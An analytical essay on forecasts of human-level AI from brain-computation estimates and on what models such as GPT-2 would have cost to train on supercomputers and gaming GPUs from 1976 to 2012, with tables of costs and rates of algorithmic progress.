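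The price forecast was far too optimistic. According to Moravec's later figures, a computer as fast as a PDP-10 still cost about $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them instead of a million. Part of the error came from his starting point, a bare LSI-11 with extra memory, which fell far short of a complete PDP-10. In about 2000, a million dollars' worth of ordinary PCs matched the speed of a million PDP-10s. A university could by then afford the computing power he had asked for, but nobody could build human-level AI with it.

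### The estimate of 1998

Moravec returned to the subject in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). This time he relied on three decades of work on computer vision. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

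Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 100 million MIPS. This was a hundred times his 1976 estimate of a million PDP-10s, at about one MIPS each.

He had also changed what he meant by affordable. The largest computers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within ten years, but to be used for physics rather than to imitate one person. He thought human-level AI would make economic sense once the hardware cost about $1,000, and he concluded from the record of prices since 1900 that this would happen in the 2020s.

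Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to the slow computers researchers used. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about one MIPS. Researchers had started with machines that cost millions of dollars and ended with $10,000 workstations, so cheaper computing gave them more computers rather than faster ones. Supercomputers in 1990 were about a thousand times as fast as the machines most AI researchers used.

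The paper's forecast of computing speed has held up well. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second in 2005, or roughly 100 million MIPS. By about 2023, a PC with a good gaming GPU reached the same speed on low-precision numbers for a little over $1,000. But PC memory still fell far short of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That makes 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 2023 PC with 32 gigabytes.

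The estimate is less solid than the forecast. Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. He could also have used the ratio of neurons, which he put at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. That ratio is only 1,000, and it gives one million MIPS, which the largest computers of 1998 had already passed. Many neurons in the brain have more connections than those in the retina, so a simple count probably underestimates the brain's computing power. Still, both ratios are reasonable, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

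He thought chess supported his higher figure. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brain's power to chess. Later programs undermine this argument. Hippke's tests put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level with only 68 MIPS. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have been using about one part in 1.5 million of his brain's power. The fraction depends on how good the chess program is, so it is weak evidence about Kasparov's brain.

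### Counting signals between neurons

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford instead estimated the computing power needed to *emulate* a brain, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating its parts. Their estimates rose with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that treats groups of neurons as units, to 10¹⁸ for one that simulates the signals of every neuron, to 10²² for one that follows the electrical state along each neuron's branches. They expected a million-dollar computer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 at the earliest. That year, a million dollars bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in GPUs, even with the low-precision numbers common in AI.

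Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, what a computer would need to do the brain's work without necessarily copying its parts. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second by the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of each signal:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

After comparing this method with others, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that this would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

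The physicist Steven Byrnes argues for the low end of this range in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵, and that a signal crosses each one about once every ten seconds on average. He also thinks one operation per signal is enough, since one theory of what a neuron does with its inputs amounts to a few ANDs and ORs. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks human-level AI would probably run on a high-end gaming PC capable of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

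Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not have to simulate neurons at all. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes vastly longer. Old video games give a real example. Programs that imitated the Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 MHz, well enough to play its games ran on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, but reproducing the console exactly required a 3 GHz processor. A simulation of every transistor in *Pong*, a 1972 arcade game, was still too slow to play on the fastest PC of 2011.

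By analogy, Byrnes would divide the brain's figure by perhaps another 100, though he says he is giving this number without justification. The console example supports the general point but doesn't show what number to divide by, because the programmers of the 1990s knew what each part of the console was for, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of the brain.

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted his count of signals but estimated that a GPU would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain. GPUs reach their full speed when they multiply complete tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a tiny share of the others, so a table of these connections would be mostly zeros, which the GPU would also multiply. The commenter added that fetching the connection strengths would take about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, a hundred times the memory bandwidth of the gaming GPU.

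Byrnes replied that a brain stores far less knowledge than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated that an adult stores at most 10 gigabytes, which the GPU could read 100 times per second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after another reader mentioned people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That would exceed the GPU's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes still considers the bandwidth sufficient, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. Whether he is right depends on an algorithm that nobody has written. If somebody wrote it and its stored knowledge could stay fixed, circuits like those of Taalas's HC1 would remove most of the bandwidth problem.

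These estimates imply very different dates. The dates for the largest computers are based on their speed in the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. The dates for $1,000 computers are based on the peak speed of gaming GPUs with 16- or 32-bit numbers.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Largest computer | Computer for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the further factor of 100 | 10¹² | 1997 | 2008 |
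| Moravec (1998); Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 2005 | about 2023 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not"; Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | not yet |
| The commenter's figure for GPUs | 10¹⁷ | 2018 | not yet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, every neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2022 | not yet |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, branches of neurons | 10²² | not yet | not yet |

With 16-bit numbers, some of the later dates for large machines would come sooner. The American supercomputer Summit, for example, could in theory exceed 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second in 2018.

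The dates for large computers vary less than the estimates of the brain's computing requirement. The fastest computer became a thousand times as fast between 1997 and 2008, so a thousandfold error in an estimate would move the date by only 11 years. Most estimates for doing the brain's work, rather than simulating its cells in detail, imply that the largest computers caught up with the brain between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. Cheap computers improved more slowly over this range, so the same error would move their date by more than 15 years.

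### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that such comparisons cannot date AI. He wrote his argument as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building intelligent systems, and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge. Forecasters, he argued, can graph only the first. The computing power needed falls as people learn more, while the computing power available rises, and human-level AI becomes possible when the two meet.

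On this view, the brain provides a single figure, for a system that evolution produced by very different means. Yudkowsky compared that figure with the brain's energy use of about 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy so differently that nobody would predict AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and he expected them to use computation just as differently. In another discussion, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually ran human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them hundreds of years to learn how. Such a computer carried out about 100 million instructions per second, a millionth of Moravec's 1998 figure.

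McCarthy had said much the same to Moravec 45 years earlier. He wrote that existing computers might be enough with better ideas, and that a billion times the power might not be enough with the ideas of 1976. The history of chess programs also supports this view, since better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed to match a champion.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, gave the best answer in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He was defending *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra started from estimates of the brain's computation and worked out how much computation it might take to train a system of similar size with current methods. She allowed for better algorithms and cheaper chips, and her median date was about 2050.

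Karnofsky argued that such a calculation gives rough limits rather than a date, as he also did in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra had estimated the cost of one expensive route to AI. Somebody may find a cheaper route before anyone can afford that one, so the calculation gives only a loose upper limit on when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky had objected that this limit holds only if the expensive route leads to human-level AI at all, which he doubted. He expected OpenAI's GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

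Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by about 2010, or 2010–2020 allowing for errors. He called it "impressively good", even though he expected something comparable around 2060. Most people in 1988 would have said that such machines were a long way off, and Moravec's answer was closer than theirs to Karnofsky's own. A weakness of this defence is that it judges one forecast by another. Moravec's earlier forecast, which gave a date of 1986, would look much worse by the same standard.

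Events since then support parts of both positions. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving, and says that events have mostly favoured her assumptions over those of her critics. But he adds that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Comparisons with the brain have misled forecasters in both directions, since Moravec's forecast of 1976 was too early by at least 40 years and Cotra's now looks too late.

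Training is one reason the brain is a poor guide. Moravec foresaw in 1998 that manufacturers would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the result, but how much training a system needs depends on how it learns. At Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years. Meta used over ten times as much to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is small for a language model and far less capable than a 20-year-old in most kinds of work. Either current methods learn much less from each operation than a brain does, or the brain does far more than 10¹⁴ operations per second.

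Yudkowsky's objection affects a date differently if the date already assumes a known method. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, a government could have run a human-level system on the largest computer of 2008, provided the machine had enough memory and somebody supplied the finished program. A better program would make the date earlier, but we can't tell from the brain how much earlier.

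## What today's models would have cost to train on older machines

Researchers can estimate what today's models would have cost to train on older machines because they have the programs and rough figures for the computation used in training. Comparisons with the brain, by contrast, give a date only for a program that nobody has written.

### The formula and the budget

The first step is to find out how many machines the job needs:

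machines = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × time allowed)

cost = machines × price + electricity

The feasible year is the first one in which this cost falls within a given budget. A longer training run needs fewer machines, but if it takes too long, someone else may have already trained a better model on newer chips by the time it finishes. In a study of how far training can grow, Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months. If the owner has other work for the machines afterwards, the run should be charged only for the share of their working life that it uses.

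Three published calculations use this method or a similar one. They all assume programmable machines and today's training methods, so they leave out any savings from custom circuits or better algorithms.

A small training budget is $100 million, roughly the price of one leading supercomputer. The usual precedents for a large one are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion and Apollo $19.4 billion in the money of the time, and each took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The same share would have been about $34 billion in 1997 and $65 billion in 2012. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put it at $122 billion today. Limiting the budget to one peak year's spending is fairly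 cautious, since Apollo's total cost was more than six times what it spent in 1966.

Comparing costs and budgets in the money of the time is safest, because the choice of conversion method can more than double an old budget. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the cost of the whole lunar effort at $288 billion in 2019 dollars when adjusted for inflation, but $702 billion when converted as the same share of GDP.

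### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The blogger dynomight compared four estimates of GPT-2's training compute, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. In late 2005 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. At 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would have needed

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

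An estimate based on 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second is too optimistic, because BlueGene/L reached that speed in the standard supercomputer test, which suits such machines unusually well. TOP500 (2005) gives the machine's theoretical peak as 3.67 × 10¹⁴, so the test ran at 76% of peak, while large training runs usually reach 30–50%. At 30%, training GPT-2 would have taken 105 days.

BlueGene/L reached about that speed on real work. InformationWeek's *IBM Supercomputer Hits New Top Speed As Competition Looms* reports that it ran one of the laboratory's simulation programs at 1.015 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 28% of peak, for more than seven hours. Training might have been harder to spread over the machine. GPT-2 was trained on 512 passages of text at a time, so 128 of BlueGene/L's 65,536 chips would have had to share each passage and keep exchanging intermediate results. The machine's 32,000 gigabytes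 of memory would have been more than enough, since training a model of GPT-2's size takes some 24 gigabytes for the parameters and the numbers used to adjust them.

The uncertainty about GPT-2 itself matters more. At 30% utilisation, dynomight's estimates range from 20 days to almost nine months. The lowest counts only one pass through the training data, although GPT-2 was trained for several. One of the two highest comes from a model of the same size that another team trained on 14 times as much data. The true figure is therefore probably in between.

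dynomight gives the price of BlueGene/L as $290 million, but that was for two machines. As Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) explains, the contract also included a computer called ASCI Purple. Tech Monitor puts BlueGene/L's part at around $100 million. If the laboratory kept the machine for five years, 105 days of its time cost about $6 million. Electricity would have added about $500,000, at the 13 cents per kilowatt-hour implied by the laboratory's own forecast of its bill. So GPT-2 was technically feasible by 2005 for the price of one supercomputer, or for a few million dollars if somebody else wanted to use the machine for the rest of its life.

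The large budget moves the date back to about 1997. The fastest computer that year, ASCI Red, had a peak speed of about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s and cost roughly $50 million. At 30% utilisation, 235 of them could have trained GPT-2 in three months for about $12 billion. But together they would have had more than two million processors, or over 4,000 for each passage of text, and probably no one could have kept so many busy. A year-long run would have needed only 59 machines, at about $3 billion. Even then, the buyer would have paid 30 times the price of BlueGene/L to train the model eight years earlier.

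### A larger model on gaming cards

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, which were Nvidia gaming GPUs. Epoch AI later used a simulator to estimate the largest training run possible in three months with an unlimited number of these cards. It came to about 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion at around $300 each.

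The simulator divides the work in three ways. It keeps 1,024 copies of the model, which learn from different examples and regularly combine what they have learned. It splits the layers of each copy into 32 groups, which work in sequence like stations on an assembly line. It shares the multiplications within a layer among 512 cards. Multiplying the three numbers gives 16.8 million cards.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the networks of 2012 could have linked this many cards because each card was slow. Epoch AI assumes that each card could exchange 1 gigabyte per second with other computers, compared with 100 for Nvidia's newer H100. But the H100 does arithmetic about 600 times as fast, so the old card had about six times as much network capacity for each operation. However, Epoch AI guessed some of the inputs, such as the delay of a message, and nobody has ever connected 16 million GPUs.

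Epoch AI describes the result as a model as big as GPT-4, which understates it. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would have needed only about 3.4 million cards, costing $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs OpenAI used to train it cost around $400 million. Ten years of progress cut the price of the chips for this model by a factor of only 2.5, although the newer chips also used much less electricity.

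The $5 billion is sensitive to two assumptions. One is utilisation, which follows from the other numbers:

10²⁶ / (16 million × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 7.9 million seconds) ≈ 0.5

At 30% instead of 50%, the job would take 27 million cards and $8 billion. The estimate also depends on the price of each card. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* gives a launch price of $499 in November 2010 for a version with half the memory Epoch AI assumes. At that price, even 16 million cards would cost $8 billion.

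Each card drew up to 244 watts, so together they could have drawn 3.9 gigawatts. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI roughly doubles the power of the GPUs to cover other equipment, such as the surrounding computers and the network, adds 20% for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that average power is three quarters of the maximum. On the same assumptions, the 2012 machine would use about 7 gigawatts on average, more than New York City's average of 5.7 gigawatts. Three months of electricity would cost about $900 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. New power stations would cost much more, about $10 billion for the 9.5 gigawatts the machine would need at its maximum, based on Berg and Ho's estimate of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts of gas-fired plants.

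Buying the cards would also have been difficult. In the last quarter of 2011, manufacturers shipped 16.1 million graphics cards of every kind, according to Jon Peddie Research figures reported by De Maesschalck (2012). Nvidia's share was 63.4%, or about 10 million, and most of those had smaller chips than the GTX 580. The whole market was worth $14.9 billion that year, as TechSpot reported, so the order would have been a third to a half of it. A government would probably have had to order a year or two ahead and pay for extra factory capacity.

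Two million computers, each holding eight cards, might have cost another $5 billion at $2,500 each (a guess). With the cards at their launch price, the total is then about $24 billion:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 16 million cards at $499 | $8 billion |
| Computers to hold them | $5 billion |
| Power stations | $10 billion |
| Electricity for three months | $1 billion |

At 30% utilisation, the total cost rises by two thirds to $40 billion, still well within the large budget of $65 billion for 2012. The card went on sale in late 2010, so a determined government could perhaps have finished training in 2011 or 2012 if it had ordered early enough.

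### The same computation on Titan

MIT FutureTech bases its $12 billion estimate for Titan on a cost of $97 million for one machine and an upgrade. Running at 25% of its peak speed of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, one Titan would perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in seven years. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would bring its total cost over that period to $127 million. The 67 Titans would therefore cost $8.5 billion in 2012 dollars, or $12 billion after inflation. Converting by share of GDP instead would give about $16 billion.

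These results change a lot with the assumptions, especially the deadline:

| Assumption | Titans needed | Cost in 2012 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 25% utilisation, seven years | 67 | $8.5 billion |
| 10% utilisation | 168 | $21 billion |
| 50% utilisation | 34 | $4.3 billion |
| Machines last 3.5 years | 134 | $15 billion |
| Finish in one year, no later use | 470 | $48 billion |
| Finish in three months, no later use | 1,880 | $184 billion |

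MIT FutureTech's estimate is best understood as the price of the computing time, because few people would want to wait seven years for a model. With the large budget, a government could have paid to get the result in a year, but not in three months.

Titans would cost $184 billion for a job that gaming cards of the same period could do for about $24 billion, including power stations. The estimates differ partly because MIT FutureTech uses Titan's speed with 64-bit numbers, while Epoch AI uses the gaming card's speed with 32-bit numbers. Titan's GPUs were about three times as fast at 32 bits, which is accurate enough for training. Using the 32-bit speed lowers the cost in the first row to just under $3 billion. Applying MIT FutureTech's method to the GTX 580, with a seven-year life and 25% utilisation, gives 1.1 million cards and a cost of about $1.4 billion, mostly for electricity. That figure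 leaves out cooling and the computers that hold the cards, so the two machines cost fairly similar amounts under the same method.

### ENIAC and a misplaced trillion

Changing the assumptions makes no practical difference for ENIAC. MIT FutureTech assumes it ran at full speed for all nine years of its life without breaking down. Building it and powering it for that time cost about $724,000, and it would have performed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training would therefore take 700 trillion ENIACs, which would have cost about $5 × 10²⁰ in the money of the time, or two billion times the American GDP of 1946. MIT FutureTech's figure of $9 × 10²¹ includes a multiplier of 16.93 for inflation.

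The paper then says that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan and 114-fold from Titan to the present. The second figure is right, but the first is about a thousand times too large, since the paper's own prices give a fall of about 720 billion-fold. The first fall was therefore about 6 billion times as large as the second, not over 6 trillion times as the paper claims.

The mistake affects MIT FutureTech's argument that better hardware mattered far more than investment until 2012. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment grew by 1.5 times a year from 1946 to 2012, or about 420 billion-fold, and concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more. With the corrected figure, hardware efficiency grew only 1.7 times more. But "investment" can't mean money here, since a dollar in 1946 would have become $420 billion by 2012. A factor of 1.5 a year is close to the growth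 in the computation that researchers used to train their models, which already includes the effect of better hardware. If MIT FutureTech measured that, cheaper computing explains practically all of the growth up to 2012, and its conclusion is still correct.

### How 10²⁶ compares with current models

MIT FutureTech's 2026 figure of $105 million for 10²⁶ FLOP covers 70 million hours on rented H100s, at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and it gets the same cost from rental prices as from depreciation and electricity. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $98 million at the same rate. The two results are close partly by chance, because Epoch AI assumes a higher rent of about $2 an hour, but its figures also imply a higher utilisation of 57%. At $2 an hour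 and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million.

The electricity needed for training has changed much more than the price of the chips. Training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 62 gigawatt-hours per 10²⁶ FLOP. Gaming cards from 2012 would have needed about 15,600 gigawatt-hours per 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also reports that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued, a leading model of mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but developers have mostly not published the numbers to confirm this. The target of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 and perhaps a twenty-fifth of that used for the largest models of 2026.

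Training Grok 4 on 2012 GPUs would have cost five times as much as the 10²⁶ FLOP model, or $120–200 billion, which is two to three years of spending at Apollo's peak rate. Berg and Ho assume that GPUs do 30% more work for the same money each year. At that rate, prices fall fivefold in about six years, so a government that could afford 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012 could have trained a model the size of Grok 4 on the same budget in about 2018.

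These prices cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Someone who already knew how to train the final model could skip most of that.

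## How better algorithms and custom hardware would move the date

Better algorithms would reduce the arithmetic included in these prices, and custom circuits would make each operation cheaper, so either could allow an earlier date. Published rates of algorithmic progress seem large enough to make that date decades earlier, but much of that progress would not have helped anyone with an old computer.

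### How fast the arithmetic shrinks

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If that falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, methods have become ten times as efficient. The figure usually includes gains from better training text as well as from better programs.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and got about sixfold. They combined 38 tests into one capability score for 179 models and assumed that

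capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

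The weak point is *k*, because measuring it required models of different sizes made with the same methods and data, and Ho and colleagues had only three such families, all from Meta. One family gave a factor of 4 and another gave 20. Including statistical error, the range was 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025. It tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level of ability, even if another model reached that level earlier. Developers who are catching up can use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of its training compute. A government training the first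 language model in 1997 could not have used distillation, because there would have been no larger model to learn from.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but he explains why this is hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times as efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough for that. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain, and that some of the rest appears only when developers train on a large scale.

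### Gains that need a large computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main improvements since 2012, such as better ways to adjust the weights or to keep numbers in a useful range. Most of these improvements each saved less than half the computation. Multiplied together, the separate savings would have made a model 21.7 times as efficient, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient because some of them overlapped.

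Two changes mattered much more at larger scales. One was the move from *LSTMs*, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary, to transformers, which can look back at every earlier word. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues required better predictions from both. The other was a new rule for dividing computation between enlarging the model and training it on more text. The old and new rules give similar results when computation is limited, but the difference grows as computation increases.

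The total gain from the methods of 2012–2023 therefore depends on the size of the training run. The middle figure in the table comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by one of the same researchers.

| Training compute | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20 times |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 times |

The last row is an extrapolation. Ho notes in the Epoch AI article that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. The figure in that row could be very inaccurate, but the smaller gains at small scale were measured directly.

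*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how limited compute can restrict the gains from better algorithms. Suppose capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithm and *T* is training compute. A developer with *A* = 1,000 and *T* = 10 reaches 10,000. If capability instead equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, an algorithm helps only as far as there is compute to exploit it. The same developer reaches only 100, and a better algorithm would add nothing. Real methods lie somewhere between these two cases.

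The lower rows of the table apply when modern methods are used on an old computer. An estimate based on the full 3,360-fold gain would be about 22 times too optimistic for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it started from GPT-2's 10²¹ FLOP, it would also count the transformer twice, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Only improvements made since 2019 can reduce GPT-2's figure.

### A 1989 network with later methods

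In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 to try later methods on it. Yann LeCun's team had trained the original for three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on his laptop. The original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection, and his copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits.

He then kept the network the same size and added methods researchers had adopted since 1989. These included shifting the training images slightly to make them more varied, and switching off random units during training so that the network didn't rely too heavily on any of them. Errors fell from 82 to 32. The new methods needed about 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which would have taken the Sun ten days instead of three.

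A researcher in 1989 could easily have run the Sun workstation for those ten days. The better methods made the network more accurate but used more computation than the original. Karpathy improved it further by using about seven times as many images, which would have taken the workstation roughly ten weeks.

### GPT-2 with a twentieth of the arithmetic

Karpathy later wrote nanochat, a short program for training small language models cheaply. Its *Leaderboard* ranks runs on eight H100 GPUs by how quickly they beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. A run in January 2026 took 3.04 hours and 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one twenty-third of the 10²¹ estimated for GPT-2. By March the record was 1.80 hours, set by a run that used changes an automated AI research program had found. The leaderboard gives no FLOP total for that run, but it used 27% less training than the January run for a model of the same depth,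 which suggests about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The 23-fold reduction is uncertain mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation GPT-2's training used. dynomight's lowest and highest estimates would make the reduction 4-fold or 58-fold. Part of the reduction comes from avoiding waste, since OpenAI went through the same text many times, whereas nanochat trains on a larger collection of filtered text. That text may also suit the tests particularly well, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* warns of this problem in a similar comparison. The nanochat documentation compares the resulting model to a "kindergartener".

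A 23-fold gain over seven years is about 1.6-fold a year, far below the general estimates. The next table shows what each rate would mean for ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, at 30% utilisation.

| Gain since 2019 | Compute to match GPT-2 | Time on one ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²¹ FLOP | 59 years |
| 23-fold in total (nanochat) | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times a year | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10 days |
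| 6 times a year | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 hours |
| 10 times a year | 10¹⁴ | 3 minutes |

No run on the leaderboard comes anywhere near the last three rows. Those rates may describe leading models well, but they don't describe GPT-2.

The yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on the starting date, as a contest with a smaller network shows. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, follows a competition to train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s. The record training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold gain in under two years, or more than sixfold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* treats the 45-minute program as typical of 2019 and gets 1.6 times a year from nearly the same gain. Only the total gain matters for dating old hardware, because a hindsight algorithm would provide all of it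 at once.

With nanochat's methods, ten ASCI Reds could have matched GPT-2 in about three months, for roughly $500 million. The original computation would have needed 235 machines and $12 billion. The smaller job would also have been far easier to divide, with about 360 processors sharing each passage of text instead of more than 4,000. For about the price of one supercomputer, GPT-2 could have been matched in 2000 instead of 2005. The American government bought ASCI White in 2000 for $110 million. With a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would have needed four and a half months.

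### What a factor is worth in years

That five-year shift follows from how fast computers were improving. The fastest machine became a thousand times as fast between 1997 and 2008, or ten times as fast every 3.7 years. A 23-fold saving is therefore worth

3.7 × log₁₀(23) ≈ 5 years

Prices fell more slowly before that. The Cray-1, the leading scientific computer of 1976, cost about $8 million and had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s. ASCI Red offered 1,800 times as much speed per dollar 21 years later, a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years. At that rate, a 23-fold saving would have brought the date forward by almost nine years, and a machine with a hundredfold gain from specialisation could have come 13 years early.

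### GPT-2 in the late 1970s

Special hardware could therefore have mattered most in the decades when progress was slowest. The calculation below is new, not a published estimate. It uses round figures for prices and speeds and assumes a budget of $1 billion, unadjusted for inflation. In 1978, that was about a ninth of what the American government would have spent on a program that took the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak.

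With that money, the buyer could have ordered 125 Cray-1s. A second choice was the AP-120B from Floating Point Systems, a programmable box that sped up arithmetic for a smaller computer. It reached 12 million FLOP/s and cost perhaps $50,000. A third was a fixed array of multiplier chips. From about 1977, the electronics company TRW sold the MPY16, which could only multiply two 16-bit whole numbers. Suppose each multiplication took 200 nanoseconds, and each chip used 5 watts and cost $200 in bulk. Adders, memory, circuit boards and power supplies might bring the cost of each unit to $500.

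| | Cray-1 | AP-120B | Multiplier array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $8 million | $50,000 | $500 |
| Units for $1 billion | 125 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Operations per second, each | 160 million | 12 million | 10 million |
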